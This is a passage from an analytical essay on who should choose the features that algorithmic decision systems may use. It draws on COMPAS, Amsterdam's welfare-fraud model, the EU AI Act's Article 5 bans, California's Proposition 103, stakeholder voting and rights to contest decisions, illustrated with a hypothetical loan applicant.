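The developer often decides by default. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies buy predictive models much as they buy equipment, and so leave policy choices to the vendor. Their main example is Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government conceded that taking sex into account might raise "a serious constitutional question", but advised against hearing the case, partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Courts had used the tool in thousands of cases, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin officials had ever discussed how it should use sex.

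Wisconsin doesn't seem unusual. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed.

Mulligan and Bamberger would treat these choices like other government rules. An agency would have to consult experts, invite public comment and give reasons that a court could review. This would ensure that an official had considered whether sex should be on the list, though it can't guarantee a good list. It would also meet Jorgensen's demand that people know in advance which features count. But the process would cause delays, and an agency with dozens of models may write the same standard justification for all of them.

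### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for errors or fraud. The subject was sensitive because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that used nationality. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed Amsterdam's attempt in a 2025 investigation.

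Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcode, because postcode might act as a proxy. The city chose a model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones, the developers reweighted the past cases to correct this.

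The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Members objected to the project itself because they feared that it would discriminate and that the city would treat people who needed help as suspected fraudsters. The council had no power to stop the project.

The city abandoned the model after a 2023 trial on roughly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

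Choosing features carefully did not prevent the Amsterdam pilot's errors from falling unevenly, and nobody could have learned this from the feature list alone. The list would probably have satisfied most respondents in the bail surveys, since it contained no sensitive trait and its features were obviously connected to welfare eligibility.

It also shows how the question put to an affected group can limit the group's influence. Asking benefit recipients which 15 features to use assumes there should be a model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts authorization first in its account of public control of AI. People would decide whether to permit a system at all, and could set conditions it must meet before anyone uses it, such as a maximum level of bias. Under such a rule, the Participation Council might have blocked the model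 before the pilot. The city could reply that caseworkers' judgments may be biased too, and that stopping the project early would have left those judgments unexamined.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

A legislature can settle some choices for everyone. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. Two of these bans restrict which facts may count against a person.

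One prohibition concerns social scoring, which means evaluating people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as governments. Such a score is unlawful if it leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or whether someone has internet access. Amsterdam's features seem to be permitted under this rule.

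The other ban covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Under the Act's preamble, characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car can't justify such a prediction on their own. But police may use a system to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

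Both bans restrict how features are used rather than listing forbidden features. A person's debts may count when they apply for a loan, but not as the basis for predicting that they will steal. The law is therefore more precise than a general ban on debt as a feature, and it fits the view that a feature can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

The drawback is uncertainty, especially about the word "solely". A developer might add one weak fact about a suspect's conduct to twenty facts about his background and argue that the ban no longer applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, any such addition must be real, substantial and meaningful. Courts, which aren't bound by the guidelines, will have to decide what this means in particular cases.

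The bans also don't cover most decisions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons complains in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that, apart from these narrow categories, the Act doesn't address whether AI belongs in fields such as child protection. Article 5 wouldn't help Ana, because a lender that uses her job type and age to estimate whether she will repay is using facts clearly relevant to loans.

### Proposition 103

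California voters chose features directly. In November 1988 they faced five competing ballot measures, after a campaign on which insurers spent more than $60 million. Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51% of the vote. It requires insurers to base car premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, annual mileage, and years of driving experience. The state's insurance commissioner may allow other factors that have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss".

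The commissioner's list has included the type of car, marital status, students' grades and the cost of claims in the area where the driver lives. It also included sex until 2019, when a regulation removed it. Voters fixed the most important features, an elected official chooses which others are eligible, and insurers build their models within those limits.

The order of importance was harder to enforce than the list. For years, regulations let insurers average the weights of the optional factors, so a single one, such as location, could count for more than the factors the voters had named. Rules adopted in 2006 required each optional factor to weigh less than any of the three main ones. If location has a larger effect than a main factor in an insurer's data, the insurer now has to reduce the weight of location or increase the weights of the main factors.

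Limiting the effect of location on premiums moves money between drivers. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of careful city and rural drivers, who cost it $1,200 and $800 each per year. If it has to halve the effect of location, it will charge them $1,100 and $900. City drivers save $100, and rural drivers, who are no worse at driving, pay $100 more. The rule could still be right, since where people live is weak evidence of how carefully they drive. But the measure unsurprisingly did best around Los Angeles, where premiums were high.

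The 1988 vote is weak evidence of what Californians thought about particular features. The same measure was also meant to cut premiums by 20% and made the commissioner an elected official, which probably interested voters more than the ranking of mileage. Later votes on one feature are better evidence. Proposition 103 bars insurers from penalizing drivers for having had no previous insurance. In 2003 the legislature allowed discounts for drivers who had been continuously insured with any company, but a court struck the law down because the legislature may amend the measure only to further its purposes. Voters then rejected ballot measures in 2010 and 2012 that would have allowed similar discounts and were backed with money from the insurer Mercury and its chairman.

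These votes suggest that the public can decide on a single feature when campaigns explain what is at stake. They also show that such decisions are hard to change. Even if better data showed that one of the three main factors no longer predicted accidents, neither the commissioner nor an ordinary majority of legislators could remove it.

### Who counts as affected

Many people would let those affected by the model decide. Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that people affected by an activity should control it, but admits that it is hard to say exactly who they are. Bachmann and colleagues also leave open how to identify stakeholders and how much weight each should get.

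The lender's records show how much can depend on this. Suppose the lender now lends to everyone and charges each borrower according to estimated risk. Each borrower prefers the list of features that gives them the lowest estimate, and the borrowers vote on the four possible lists.

| Who may vote | Largest group of voters | List they choose | Ana's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | Employees aged 30 or older (55%) | Job type and age | 12% |
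| The self-employed | Those aged 30 or older (75%) | Age only | 14.5% |
| Borrowers under 30 | Employees (83%) | Job type only | 18% |

Ana would prefer a list with no features, which would give her an estimate of 10%, but she is in the minority each time. Choosing who may vote therefore has the same difficulty as choosing a reference class, since she belongs to several affected groups and each wants something different. In the vote of all borrowers, the people with the lowest risk are the majority. They choose the list that lowers their own estimate to 4.8% and raises everyone else's above 10%.

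A veto for minorities might help. Bachmann and colleagues mention a "proportional veto", which lets a group of voters strike out options in proportion to its size. With four lists, a group with more than a quarter of the votes could remove one, and a group with more than half could remove two. Older employees would strike out the list with no features and the list with only age. Young employees and older self-employed borrowers, who together have 40% of the votes, would strike out the list with both features, which is their worst. This leaves the list with only job type, which is the worst for Ana. Young self-employed borrowers have 5% of the votes, too few to veto anything.

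Real voters may be less selfish. In the survey of 329 Americans, respondents' age, sex and race had no clear connection with how fair they thought it was to use that same trait. But most of them had little reason to expect a bail hearing of their own. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as less fair when it decided against them. People are more likely to vote in their own interest on insurance and credit, since nearly everyone pays for insurance or applies for a loan.

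A citizens' assembly could reduce this problem. Its randomly selected members would hear from experts and from people like Ana before deciding. Bogiatzis-Gibbons favours such assemblies but warns that experts can capture them unless members hear from competing experts. Each assembly is also expensive, and there are thousands of models, so officials would still make most decisions.

### Dividing the decision

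Since no candidate has both the necessary knowledge and a good claim to decide, it makes sense to divide the work. A public body could decide which features are eligible and leave statisticians to choose among them. Bachmann and colleagues describe two similar arrangements for choosing a model's design. Experts can remove designs that are too weak for the task and let the public choose from the rest, or the public can veto designs it finds unacceptable. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that people vote on kinds of data, because few voters have views on thousands of individual items.

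This division spares statisticians from deciding whether age may count and legislators from estimating how much it matters. But the two questions are hard to separate. Suppose a public body bans age to protect the young. The statisticians must then choose between using job type alone and using no features, and they choose job type because it predicts better. Ana's estimate rises to 18%. The body might have preferred using no features, but it never compared complete lists of features.

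A better procedure would have the statisticians report the effects of each list of features before the body decides. For the lender with a 15% threshold, the report could be short, and a legislator could form an opinion on it without understanding squared error. With both features, the lender refuses 1,200 past borrowers who repaid. Banning age raises this number to 1,640, and all the additional people are under 30. With no features, the lender refuses nobody but earns $75,000 less than with both.

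The public body would also have to say what the statisticians should aim for, because a profit-seeking lender and a cooperative that could both use job type and age would still choose different lists of features. Mulligan and Bamberger make the broader point that policy enters a model through the outcome it predicts and the data it learns from, as well as its features.

The arrangement is weakest when permitted features reveal a banned one, or when a language model reads a whole file without a written list of features. The public body would then have to regulate the model's decisions instead of its features. That requires more technical knowledge and would bring back the dependence on experts that the arrangement was supposed to reduce.

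### Contesting a classification

A general list of permitted features can't anticipate every case. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of software that assessed how much home care people needed. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human official would have seen the absurdity, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

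A right to contest would give the person scored some control. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an institution to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Other models with equal support disagree about the person.
- The file contains a mistake. If Ana has taken a salaried job since the lender last updated its records, a model that uses only job type should give her 8%, not 18%.
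- A fact outside the feature list would change the result. Under the same model, her age is such a fact, because it lowers her estimate to 12%.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already give people rights to such evidence. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can express their point of view and contest the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover some credit scores. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people see their own data and test how changing it would affect their score. They accept that lenders may find this costly and may worry about revealing trade secrets.

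To justify the third ground, they offer a theorem that an ideal model makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it has more evidence. This holds when the threshold treats both kinds of error as equally bad, or when the count weights errors by how bad they are, but it can fail otherwise. Ana's lender treats a default as much worse than a lost customer. With no features, it makes 1,000 wrong decisions, all of them loans to people who default. With both features, it makes 1,900, because it wrongly refuses 1,200 people and still lends to 700 who default. Its profit is higher with both features, but the applicants it wrongly refuses may not consider this an improvement.

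Courts are the usual place to contest a decision when an institution refuses to change it. They can hear facts that no list of features includes, and they have to give reasons. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Challengers won or settled 101 of the 109 cases in which they got at least partial access to evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they got none. Six of the eight defeats with access were claims against online platforms, which American law largely protects from liability for what their users post.

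The contrast doesn't show that 93% of people would win if they were given access. Stewart stresses that weak cases rarely reach court and that the sample includes actions by government agencies with large resources. A single researcher also classified all the cases, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with such claims would probably do better anyway. The cases do support Stewart's more modest point that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't test it.

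Courts are less suited to setting the list of permitted features. They hear the disputes people bring, usually after the harm has happened, and under Cheng's method they choose only between the reference classes the parties propose.

A right to contest can also undo a ban. Suppose a law forbids the lender to ask about age, but applicants may volunteer any fact that helps them. Ana mentions that she is under 30, and her estimate falls from 18% to 12%. Employees over 30 also mention their age, because doing so lowers their estimate from 8% to 4.8%. An employee who says nothing is then probably under 30, so the lender can raise that person's estimate from 8% to 15%, and the ban no longer protects young employees.

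The law could forbid lenders to draw conclusions from silence, but this would be hard to enforce. It could also forbid applicants to mention their age when they contest a decision. The ban would then protect young employees, but Ana could not use the one fact that would get her the loan.
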